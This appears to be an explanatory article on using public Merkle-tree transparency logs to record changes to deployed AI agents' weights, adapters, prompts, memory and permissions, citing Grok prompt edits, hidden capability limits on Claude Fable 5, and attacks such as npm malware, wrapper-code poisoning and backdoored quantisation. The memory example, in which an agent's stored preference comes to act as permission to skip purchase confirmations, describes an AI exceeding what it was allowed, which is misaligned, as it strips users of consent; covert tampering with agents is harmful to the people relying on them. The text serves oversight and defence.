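# Public append-only logs of weight, memory and permission changes in deployed AI agents

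## What can change in a deployed agent, and who needs to know

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading files, running code, sending messages or spending money on someone's behalf. The company that runs the agent, its operator, can alter it at any moment, often without the people who rely on it noticing. A transparency log is a public list of signed entries that anyone can check and nobody can alter or remove unnoticed. Engineers first built such logs for website certificates. It is an open question whether they could also expose every change to a running agent's weights, memory or permissions to people who do not trust its operator. No operator appears to run a log that covers all three, so most of the evidence comes from web certificates, software signing, and services such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles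 AI requests on servers whose software Apple lists in a public log.

### The edits to Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI explained nearly two days later, in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Newsday (2025) attributed the edit to an employee. xAI did not name anyone or release the text of the edit. It admitted that the edit had "circumvented" its review process, and promised extra checks and a monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could review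 "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

This was the second such case in three months. In February, users of X had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that the company removed it once people pointed it out.

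The GitHub page where xAI published Grok's prompts proved incomplete in July 2025. On the night of 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic material. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the instructions xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the page's history. Staff updated the page by hand, so the public could review only the changes that somebody had remembered to upload.

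### The parts of agent state

More than the system prompt can change in a deployed agent. Here, "agent state" means everything that determines what an agent does and is allowed to do: its weights, adapters, instructions, memory, tools and permissions.

Weights are the billions of numbers in a model that training adjusts. An operator changes them by loading a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, onto its servers, and can do so without changing the product name users see. Some operators rarely do this, but the code editor Cursor has shipped new weights as often as every five hours.

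An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its main weights file. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's system card, a long safety document, disclosed that Anthropic would weaken the answers to requests about building frontier AI models. The passage that Willison (2026) quoted lists the methods: prompt modification, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the usual way to make an adapter) and steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal signals while it runs. The user would see no sign of this. Anthropic put the affected share at roughly 0.03% of traffic and apologised after a day of protest (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests now go visibly to an older model. Such a change applies to one request and not the next, so an accurate log of which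 main weights file was running could still have missed it.

Instructions and settings change more often than weights do, and small edits can matter. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, and the agent lost track of the reasons for its actions. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's staff at first found the complaints hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback,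 and their own tests did not reproduce the problem. Outsiders see only the effect, so they have little chance of connecting it to a change if the operator needs weeks to do so.

Unlike the other parts, memory is written mostly by the agent itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys what such agents keep between sessions: records of past conversations, facts about the user, preferences, and skills, which are procedures the agent stored after a success and can run again. It gives an example of how this can go wrong without an attack. A user likes fast checkout, the agent notes the preference over many conversations, and the note eventually works as permission to skip the confirmation before a purchase, though nobody granted that permission. Memory in such agents also tends to be poorly guarded. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a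 Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes attacks that work because memory and configuration sit in plain files with no integrity check.

Tools are the programs and services an agent can call, and permissions determine which effects the surrounding system lets it have. Both expand through routine administration, such as connecting a new service, turning on network access, opening more folders, supplying a new credential, or letting the agent delegate to a subagent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, sort these and other changes into six classes and ask whether a user's earlier consent still fits each one. Their answer depends on the terms of the consent. A new model may not change what the agent can access or affect, while a rewritten tool with the same name may do more than its name suggests. They also describe a case that no record of agent state would catch,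 in which a coding agent moves from editing files to publishing them. The stakes rise sharply, but the model, the surrounding software and the list of tools remain bit-for-bit identical.

Researchers have paid uneven attention to these changes. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 72 deal with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offer a way to roll a change back. Recording an agent's state in a form that can be compared across versions seems feasible. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) lists an agent's prompts, tools, permissions and memory settings as typed fields, and its comparison tool found all 33 changes planted between versions. Those were changes to the declared list, so the result doesn't show whether the list matches a running agent.

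Users, testers and incident responders all have reason to want a record of changes to an agent. A user who gave an agent access to a mailbox judged the agent as it was that day, but the agent keeps that access after it changes. A firm or regulator that tested an agent wants to know whether the results still apply. After a break-in, the people cleaning up need to know which parts to rebuild.

### Digests, signatures and the trouble with private records

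All the schemes for telling the people who need to know rely on two pieces of cryptography. One is the hash function, which computes a short, fixed-length string, called a digest, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line prompt or a terabyte of weights. If any bit of the input changes, the digest changes too, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. Later research can break that last property. SHA-1, an older function, was secure enough in 1995, but in 2017 researchers showed how to produce two different inputs with the same digest.

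*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay by the programmer Russ Cox, describes two uses for a digest. First, someone who receives a file's digest through a trusted channel can download the file through an untrusted one and recompute the digest to check that the file arrived intact. Second, an operator that publishes a file's digest commits itself to that file, because it cannot later pass off a different one as the original. The second use matters more for a log. However, comparing digests shows only whether two files differ, so it cannot distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from an inserted backdoor.

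A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a specific message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. An operator that signs the statement "agent A now runs weights with digest D" cannot later plausibly deny making it unless it claims that someone stole its key.

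An operator's own signed record of changes is not enough to settle a dispute about whether an agent changed. Suppose a customer believes that an agent changed on 3 March, and the operator produces a record with no change on that date. The operator could have deleted, inserted or backdated a line and signed the record again. Signing each line separately stops other people from forging lines, but it doesn't reveal omissions, because a missing line leaves no invalid signature. An honest operator therefore can't use its record to prove that the agent didn't change, since a dishonest operator could produce one that looks the same.

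The web's certificate system ran into this problem in 2011. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for which cryptographic key belongs to which website, and browsers rely on their certificates to check that they have reached the real site. There are several hundred authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site. An intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and obtained at least 531 fraudulent certificates; attackers used one to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month and had no record of some of the certificates, so the true number may never be known. Laurie and others at Google responded by designing public, append-only logs of certificates, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* dates the first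 log to March 2013. Chrome began to enforce logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple did the same that October. By then the logs had exposed thousands of certificates that the American authority Symantec had wrongly issued.

### Four culprits

How useful a log is for an agent depends on who the adversary is. The most familiar adversary is an outside attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in May 2026, malware in about 323 packages of npm, a public library of JavaScript code, altered the startup configuration of coding agents, so replacing the agents' weights would not have removed it.

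An insider works for the operator but bypasses its rules, as happened at xAI in February and May 2025, according to the company. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. Outsiders usually have only the company's word that an insider acted alone.

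The operator is the hardest party to guard against, because it owns the servers, holds the signing keys and runs the software that would write the log entries. It doesn't have to intend harm. Anthropic disclosed the hidden Fable 5 safeguards in its own document and defended them as a safety measure, and it made the Claude Code changes to try to make the product faster and terser.

The agent itself can also change its memory, skills and sometimes its configuration, which can make it hard to tell who is responsible for a change. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that reads untrusted output from a tool and stores it as a reusable rule, so an attacker may have supplied the text the agent wrote. In that case, a log entry signed with the agent's key would be genuine but would mislead readers about who was behind the change. Zhang and Zhang place the monitor that enforces permissions outside the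 agent's control, and whatever writes the log needs the same protection.

### What a log can offer

Someone guarding against any of these culprits might want to prevent a change, detect it, or prove to others that it happened. Access controls and review, such as the checks xAI promised in May 2025, can prevent changes, while a log can only help people detect and prove them. Meiklejohn and colleagues make the same point about Certificate Transparency, which doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate but lets the site's owner find it and hold the authority to account. The prospect of exposure may deter an operator or an insider, but it will not stop an attacker who can finish within an hour.

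In most cases, users of agents can now detect a change but not prove it. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive version, for its system prompt. It refused, and said yes when asked whether it had orders to refuse. Willison reported this as a measure to hide the prompt, then added that a display fault might explain it. A screenshot that seemed to show the prompt did not help much, since Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Willison concluded that nobody outside xAI could be sure what had happened.

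For a log to do better, six things must hold at once:

1. **The change is logged.** The instructions behind Grok's July posts fell at this point, since xAI's public page never contained them.
2. **The log is honest.** It keeps every entry it has accepted, unaltered and in order. Readers can check this cheaply with a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses the whole list into one digest.
3. **All readers see one log.** Otherwise a customer and an auditor could each receive a complete, consistent history, and the two histories could differ.
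4. **Someone reads it.** transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to a shop's security camera with nobody at the screen: useful for working out how a theft happened, after the goods have gone.
5. **The entry describes the real file.** Signing a false statement is as easy as signing a true one, and a log will preserve either.
6. **The running agent matches the entry.** An operator could log one set of weights and load another.

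Engineers already have standard software for checking that a log's past entries haven't been altered or removed and that all its readers see the same version. But an agent is harder for its users to check against a log than a website's certificate is. A website has to show its certificate to every browser that connects, so the browser can reject a certificate that carries no evidence of logging. An agent's user receives only its answers and actions, which don't show what weights, instructions or permissions produced them.

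## How an append-only log proves that nothing was rewritten

The easiest requirement for an agent log to meet is proof that nobody has altered, removed or reordered its past entries. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, provides this proof. The web's certificate logs use one under RFC 6962, a 2013 internet specification. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), published as its successor, RFC 9162, keeps the same tree. The tree is not specific to certificates, so it works equally well for changes to an agent.

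### From seven entries to one digest

Take an invented assistant, agent A, and assume the worst case, in which its operator also runs the log and would like to be able to edit it. By 9 March the log holds seven entries:

| Entry | Date given | Statement about agent A | Leaf digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 February | runs weights with digest W1 | a |
| 2 | 12 February | has a system prompt with digest P1 | b |
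| 3 | 20 February | may read the user's mailbox | c |
| 4 | 3 March | runs weights with digest W2 | d |
| 5 | 5 March | can call a calendar tool | e |
| 6 | 6 March | has a memory file with digest M1 | f |
| 7 | 8 March | may send mail | g |

The log's software first hashes each entry separately, which gives the seven leaf digests. It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. Each digest above the leaves is named after the leaves it covers, so "ab" is the digest computed from a and b.

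```
                  root7
                /       \
            abcd         efg
           /    \       /   \
         ab      cd   ef     g
        /  \    /  \  / \
       a    b  c   d e   f
```

With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the rules are:

```
leaf digest:    a  = H(0x00 ‖ entry 1)
parent digest:  ab = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)
```

A list rarely has exactly 4, 8 or 16 entries, so the specification also requires dividing it at the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries. Seven entries divide into four and three, and the three divide into two and one. The shape of the tree therefore depends only on the number of entries, and everyone who builds it from the same list gets the same root.

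The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from parents. Without them, the operator could present the 64-byte string a‖b as an entry, because its leaf digest would be ab. A four-entry list made of a‖b, c‖d, e‖f and entry 7 would then have the same root as the real seven-entry list. Cryptographers call such a substitute input a second preimage. The fake entries would usually look like random bytes, but an agent log might well contain real entries that do too, such as an old digest followed by a new one.

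Finally, the log's server signs the root together with the number of entries and a timestamp. This signed summary, called the tree head, is about a hundred bytes however long the log is, and it is all a reader has to keep.

### Checking one entry

Suppose a customer wants to know whether the log contains entry 4, the change of weights. She has the text of the entry and the tree head for seven entries. The server sends her an inclusion proof, which here is the list [c, ab, efg], and she computes:

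```
d     = H(0x00 ‖ entry 4)
cd    = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
abcd  = H(0x01 ‖ ab ‖ cd)
root7 = H(0x01 ‖ abcd ‖ efg)
```

If the last line matches the root in the tree head, the log contains entry 4 exactly as she has it. If the operator had changed one character of the entry, d and every digest computed from it would be different. The operator would have to break the hash function to make the altered entry pass.

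The customer needed only three digests and never saw the other six entries. Each doubling of the log adds about one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries contains about log2(n) digests. At 32 bytes per digest, a proof takes about 640 bytes for a million entries and 960 bytes for a billion. Some proofs are shorter because the tree is uneven. For example, the proof for entry 7 is just [ef, abcd].

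### Checking that the past is the same

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree identified by one tree head. It would not stop the operator from building a new tree next week with different past entries. To detect that, the customer needs an older tree head to compare with the new one.

Say she kept the one from 1 March, when the log had three entries and its root was root3. On 9 March she fetches the tree head for seven entries and asks for a consistency proof between the two. The server sends [c, d, ab, efg]. From these four digests she computes both roots:

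```
old:  root3 = H(0x01 ‖ ab ‖ c)

new:  cd    = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
      abcd  = H(0x01 ‖ ab ‖ cd)
      root7 = H(0x01 ‖ abcd ‖ efg)
```

The check works because the same ab and c go into both calculations. Suppose that on 5 March the operator had quietly replaced entry 2, the system prompt. That would change the entry's leaf digest and therefore ab, the digest above it. The operator would then have no value to send that passes both of the customer's calculations, because the new ab wouldn't give root3 in the first and the old ab wouldn't give the root of the rewritten tree in the second.

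The number of digests in the proof depends on where the old log ended. When the log grows from four entries to seven, the proof is just [efg], because the customer already holds abcd, the root of the four-entry log. For a log that has grown to n entries, Laurie and colleagues give the upper limit as log2(n), rounded up, plus one, which is four digests for seven entries and 21 for a million.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes how software can do this automatically. The program stores the size and root of the newest log it has seen, accepts a newer tree head only with a valid consistency proof, and raises an alarm if the proof fails. The customer can then publish her two signed tree heads and challenge the operator to produce the four digests that connect them, which an honest operator could do at once.

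Unlike an operator's private record, these proofs can settle part of a dispute. If the customer suspects that the agent changed on 3 March, she can use her two tree heads to show that the operator logged the new weights after 1 March and no later than 9 March. Nobody can add an entry on 20 March, date it 3 March, and pass it off as one of the first seven. But the proofs don't verify the date inside entry 4, which the operator supplied. The operator could have loaded the new weights on 3 March and logged them on 8 March, or loaded them in February.

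The protection also starts only when someone outside the company first saves a tree head. A customer who arrives in June can't tell from her own records whether the operator rewrote February's entries in April. To check, she needs a tree head that someone else outside the company saved between February and April.

### Why a chain of digests is not enough

Audit software often uses a simpler structure, the hash chain. Each record contains the digest of the record before it, so the newest digest depends on everything that came earlier:

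```
link1 = H(entry 1)
link2 = H(link1 ‖ entry 2)
link3 = H(link2 ‖ entry 3)
...
```

If the customer has link7 from a trustworthy source, a chain protects the seven entries as well as a tree does. Changing entry 2, for example, changes link2 and every link after it, including link7.

A long chain takes more work to check than a tree. To confirm that link7 covers entry 4, the customer needs link3 and entries 4, 5, 6 and 7, and must hash forward through all four entries. She needs the same entries to confirm that link3 and link7 belong to one history. This is easy with seven entries, but if she kept link3 and the chain has since grown to a million entries, she has to fetch and hash 999,997 of them, while a tree would need at most 21 digests. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that the version-control program Git has the same limitation, because it must download every new record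 to verify that a new history extends the copy on the user's machine. The customer also can't check entry 4 in a chain without receiving the later entries, or at least a digest for each.

The more serious weakness is that an operator who holds the only copy can replace entry 2, recompute link2 through link7, sign the result, and hand over a chain in which every link is valid. An ordinary laptop can recompute the links for a million short records in about a second. Such chains are "tamper-evident", as vendors like to call them, only if somebody else kept an earlier link.

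An operator that holds the only copy of a Merkle tree can rebuild it as easily as a hash chain, and its inclusion proofs will all check out. Outsiders can detect the rewrite if they have kept an old tree head, and the tree makes the comparison take so little computation and data that a phone or a browser can do it every time. For an agent whose operator changes it forty times a year, a published chain would do almost as well if several outsiders saved its newest link every day. The tree becomes worth the trouble once the log covers many agents or frequent memory updates, or when a customer should be able to check her own entries without receiving everybody else's.

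### Promised entries and actual entries

Adding an entry takes time, because the server has to place it in the tree, compute a new root and sign it. RFC 6962 spares websites this wait by letting a certificate log's server answer a submission immediately with a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed period. This period, the maximum merge delay, is usually 24 hours. Browsers accept the promise as evidence of logging, so a certificate can be in use for most of a day before anyone can find it in the log.

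Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from at least two logs with different owners, to guard against a single bad log. Anyone who holds a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, so a broken promise leaves evidence. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) mentions several incidents in which important logs broke their promises by missing the deadline. Browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses the deadline, which disrupts everyone who relied on it.

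A day's delay is tolerable for certificates, which stay in use for weeks or months, but it works badly for agents. Suppose the operator submits entry 7, permission to send mail, at 9:00 and gets a promise back. The agent could send a thousand messages by 9:05, and the operator could withdraw the permission at 10:00. Both changes might appear correctly in the log the next morning, too late for anyone to step in.

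The two cases also differ in who sees the promise. A website sends it to every browser inside its certificate, so many people hold the evidence if the promise is broken. An agent's operator would receive the promise and have no need to show it to anyone. If the operator also ran the log, it could discard both the entry and the promise. The promise is useful to the customer only if she receives it, for instance attached to the first message the agent sends after the change.

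In a stricter arrangement, the system that runs the agent applies a change only after checking an inclusion proof for it, rather than relying on a promise. Each update then has to wait for the log to add its entry, so this is practical only with a log that adds entries in seconds.

### Logs served as plain files

A newer type of certificate log, specified in static-ct-api, comes close to that speed. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, proposed it in 2023, mainly to make logs cheaper to run. An RFC 6962 log keeps its entries in a database and computes a separate answer for every request, so caching helps little. A static log publishes the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, and readers compute the proofs themselves.

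This is possible because most digests in a Merkle tree never change after the software computes them. In the example, abcd covers four finished entries and will stay the same when the log has a million. Only the digests along the right-hand edge, such as efg and the root, change as entries arrive. A full tile holds 256 neighbouring digests from one level of the tree, or 8 kilobytes, and any web server or storage service can serve copies. The reader doesn't have to trust a copy, because its contents, hashed together, must match a digest listed in the tile above, and so on up to the signed root.

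The seven-entry log would fit in one unfinished 224-byte tile containing a to g. The customer could compute every digest in the tree from that tile. For a log of 100 million records, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* puts the download for a typical proof at three full tiles and a small fragment, about 24 kilobytes. A ready-made proof would be under one kilobyte, but the tiles are the same for everybody and the reader can keep them for the next proof.

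*Static Certificate Transparency*, published by the certificate search service MerkleMap, calls the static log design "a step backward" and declines to support it. One of its complaints is that readers can no longer send in an entry's digest and get a proof back. Static logs partly make up for this by including the entry's position in the promise, which tells the reader which tiles to fetch. An agent's operator would have to pass that position on to customers, who would otherwise have to search the log for the entry.

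Static logs also reduce the merge delay. The server holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch with others, and only then replies. Aas calls the added wait small and worth accepting because it removes a common cause of log failure. Apple and Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* both cap the maximum merge delay of static logs at one minute. The cap isn't zero because a server could assign an entry its position and publish the tiles slightly later. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, adds that even an entry in the tree may take time to become visible as copies spread between servers.

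An overloaded log can delay a change. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that extra traffic overloaded one static log for half an hour on the night of 8 August 2026. Replies took up to 80 seconds, and the server rejected most submissions. It still added all accepted submissions within its 60-second limit. This was only a nuisance for certificate authorities, which can submit to another log. An agent that must wait for its log would have been stuck with its old state for those 30 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a new permission but dangerous if the operator is trying to revoke one, so it would make sense to let revocations take effect immediately and log them afterwards.

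The move to static logs is well under way in 2026 but unfinished. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, has gone furthest. It stopped accepting entries to its RFC 6962 logs in December 2025, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated in September 2026, lists only static logs as operating. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that Let's Encrypt had preferred promises from static logs since 27 March, while other large authorities still mostly used RFC 6962 logs. In the same discussion, an engineer at Google's certificate authority said the authority expected to start using static logs in the second half of the year.

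Browser rules account for some of the lag. At first, Chrome accepted a promise from a static log only if it came with one from an RFC 6962 log. *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed ending that rule, and by June 2026 it no longer appeared in Chrome's published policy. Apple still had such a rule in April 2026, according to Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Sectigo. *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* (Yang, 2026) describes a compromise by the certificate authority TrustAsia, which now offers tile downloads from its older logs.

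A new log for agents would have no old browsers to support, so its builders could use tiles from the start. They could also do away with separate promises of logging. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes certificates with public logging built in. The equivalent for an agent would be a statement of its current weights, instructions and permissions that includes proof that it was logged.

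### What the proofs leave open

All these checks would still pass if the operator kept one tree for the auditor and another for the customer. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't prevent this, so readers must trust the operator to show everyone the same entries. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* is more optimistic, because an operator that has shown the customer a false history has to keep extending it for her forever. A single comparison with the auditor's tree head would expose the false history, but someone has to make that comparison.

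An inclusion proof also doesn't show that entry 4 is the latest entry about the agent's weights, because an eighth entry might replace it. The customer can check by reading the whole log, or the log's builders can add a verifiable map, which proves the current value stored under a name.

The proofs also stay valid if an entry is false or missing, for example if the operator logs W2 and loads some other weights.

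## Recording a change of weights

Entry 4 in agent A's log records only that the agent runs weights with digest W2. But a large model is usually a folder containing several files of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on. Software companies have a standard way to condense such a folder into one signed record and put it in a public log. They designed it for models that people download, so it covers only part of what an agent's log needs.

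### From a folder of files to a log entry

Suppose the operator finishes training new weights for agent A on 12 March and wants to log them as entry 8. It could use the free model-signing library from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which released the first stable version in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format the library uses.

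The library first hashes every file in the folder. To save time on very large files, it can cut them into pieces of 1 GB, hash each piece, and then hash the list of results. This gives a different digest from hashing the file in one go, so anyone who checks the file later has to know which method the signer used. The library then writes a manifest, which lists the path and digest of each file. With invented digests, it might look like this:

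```
weights-1-of-3.safetensors    5e1c...
weights-2-of-3.safetensors    09af...
weights-3-of-3.safetensors    d27b...
config.json                   71e0...
tokenizer.json                c4d8...
```

One signature covers the whole manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that the check on a small IBM model fails after someone deletes its configuration file, even though the weights are intact. Signing each file separately would be weaker because an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions.

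The operator can sign with a key of its own or use Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how Sigstore works:

1. The signer's computer creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in to an account, for example with Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that account. The certificate typically expires after 10 minutes.
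3. The computer signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It sends the signature, the certificate and the signed digest to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof. The signer no longer needs the private key.

The operator publishes the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in a single file called a bundle. Rekor never receives the weights. Google (2025) recommends checking the signature whenever someone transfers a model or selects it for deployment.

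Nobody can steal a key after its owner discards it, but an intruder or employee could still misuse the account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a safeguard against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name, since the company can look for signatures it didn't intend. This check doesn't protect customers from the company itself, but the log entry helps them because the company can't later deny having signed those files.

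### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. However, a model can be signed without being logged, because the OpenSSF format also accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, and a bundle signed with these contains no proof from a log. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user downloads a certificate from NVIDIA's server and checks the signature against it, without consulting a log. If a thief obtained NVIDIA's key and signed a special version for one customer, these steps would not reveal it to anyone else.

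IBM has used the public log for its Granite 4.0 models. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that it signed all their weight checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Under the heading "Granite 4.2 models and earlier", IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives instructions for checking models through Sigstore. A certificate fingerprint appears above that heading, which suggests that IBM now signs newer models with its own certificate. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype from Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle, in which the site automatically signs each model as its author uploads it and logs every signature. Voluntary signing has been unpopular. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing option.

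All these signatures apply to published files. They show who released a model, but not which agents run it or since when.

### What an entry for a running agent needs

The OpenSSF format has an optional section for extra fields, although in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still listed support for it as future work. Agent A's operator could use such fields to turn a signed manifest into a useful entry:

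| Field | Example in entry 8 | Change that could go unseen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | agent A, all customers | The operator moves genuine weights from a cheaper agent to this one |
| Previous weights | W2 | The operator forgot to log a version that ran in between |
| New weights | W3 | The operator replaces the main weights |
| Adapters | none | A small add-on changes the agent's behaviour while W3 stays the same |
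| Quantised version | Q3, made from W3 | The servers run a compressed copy that someone has altered |
| Prompt template and wrapper code | T5 | Someone rewrites the instructions or the code that edits answers |
| Evaluation report | R3 | The operator tests one version and ships another, or rewrites the report later |
| Approvers | two signatures | One employee bypasses review |
| Start time | 12 March, 18:00 UTC | The new weights were already running days before the entry |

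The approvers have to sign the entry themselves, because an insider like the ones xAI blamed could otherwise type in two colleagues' names. The evaluation report should contain the digest of the exact files tested. The log can't verify the start time, but stating one commits the operator to a claim that server records or a former employee could later contradict.

The adapter field should also state when each adapter applies. A field that listed only the adapters applied to every request would have missed Anthropic's hidden safeguards for Claude Fable 5.

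The quantised version needs its own field because operators often don't run the weights they trained. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on the original weights doesn't identify which compressed file to accept. Signing only the compressed file isn't enough either, because someone who inserts a backdoor during compression can sign the result just as validly. The entry should therefore link the digests of both files. It should also include the digest of any calibration data, the statistics that guide the compression. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires this digest. Even with all three digests, outsiders often can't repeat the compression to check the link.

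One of those specifications, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), comes fairly close to an entry for a running agent. This draft internet standard, which expired in October, defines signed records for a model's training data, weights, quantised version and deployment. Each record contains the digest of the one before it. The deployment record includes the weights' digest and a start time, but it has no fields for adapters, templates or approvers. It links to the weights' origin but not to the deployment it replaced, so a reader could trace where W3 came from without learning that W2 ran before it. The draft doesn't require a public log, so an operator that held all the records could rewrite and re-sign them, as it could with a private hash chain.

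### Templates and wrapper code

The template field exists because someone can change an agent's answers without changing its weights. A prompt template is the fixed text into which software inserts a user's request, and wrapper code is the program around the model that builds the prompt and processes the answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered only the wrapper code and its settings files in fifteen deployments of language and vision models, making harmless changes such as adding a banner to each answer.

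In the five deployments that Arif and colleagues studied most closely, the alteration showed up in 91–100% of cases without any defence, and in 75–82% when signatures covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings. They attribute the failures to the way outputs were formatted, parsed or filtered.

They argue that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, because any change to the wrapper or settings then breaks the signature. This follows from how signatures work, but they did not measure it. The argument also holds only if the attacker can't sign. An operator that makes the change itself can sign the new bundle, and the log then makes the new signature public. The manifest in the OpenSSF format can already list any file, including templates and code, so an operator can close this gap without new cryptography by putting those files in the folder it signs.

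### Adapters and partial updates

The usual kind of adapter, made by low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, multiplied by a scaling factor s:

```
W = W₀ + s · B · A
```

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W₀. The operator can log such an update by hashing a small file.

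An adapter's digest is of little use unless the log entry also identifies the base weights by digest. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found an adapter on Hugging Face that its public page presented as compatible with Llama 3.1, while its configuration file named Llama 3 as the base. The mismatch accounted for a difference of 12.4 percentage points in test results. Another published adapter barely altered its base model, and no test score moved by more than half a point, but a reader of the log could not tell this from the adapter's digest.

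An operator could record a series of updates to agent A like this, where L1 and L2 are adapters and D1 is a file of differences:

```
entry 8     W3                      full weights
entry 9     W3 + L1                 adapter added
entry 10    W3 + L2                 L1 replaced by L2
entry 11    W4 = merge(W3, L2)      adapter made permanent
entry 12    W5 = W4 + D1            some weights changed
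```

To rebuild the weights as they stood after entry 10, an auditor needs the files for W3 and L2, including L2's scaling factor, but no longer needs L1. After entry 12, the auditor also needs D1 and the exact merging procedure, because each step builds on the last. If the operator loses L2 and has no full copy of W4, nobody can rebuild W5 from the earlier files. An operator that works this way should therefore save a full copy of the weights at regular intervals. It should also log the digest of the combined weights after each step, so that the auditor can find the step where a reconstruction went wrong.

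The merging procedure matters because computers round. In bfloat16, a common number format for weights, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format cannot represent 257, so adding 1 twice gives 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. An auditor who combines two updates before applying them could get weights that behave almost identically to the deployed ones but have a completely different digest. The entry should therefore specify the order of the steps, the number format and the software version. The operator can instead save the differences byte by byte, which avoids the rounding problem but may produce a file nearly as large as the weights.

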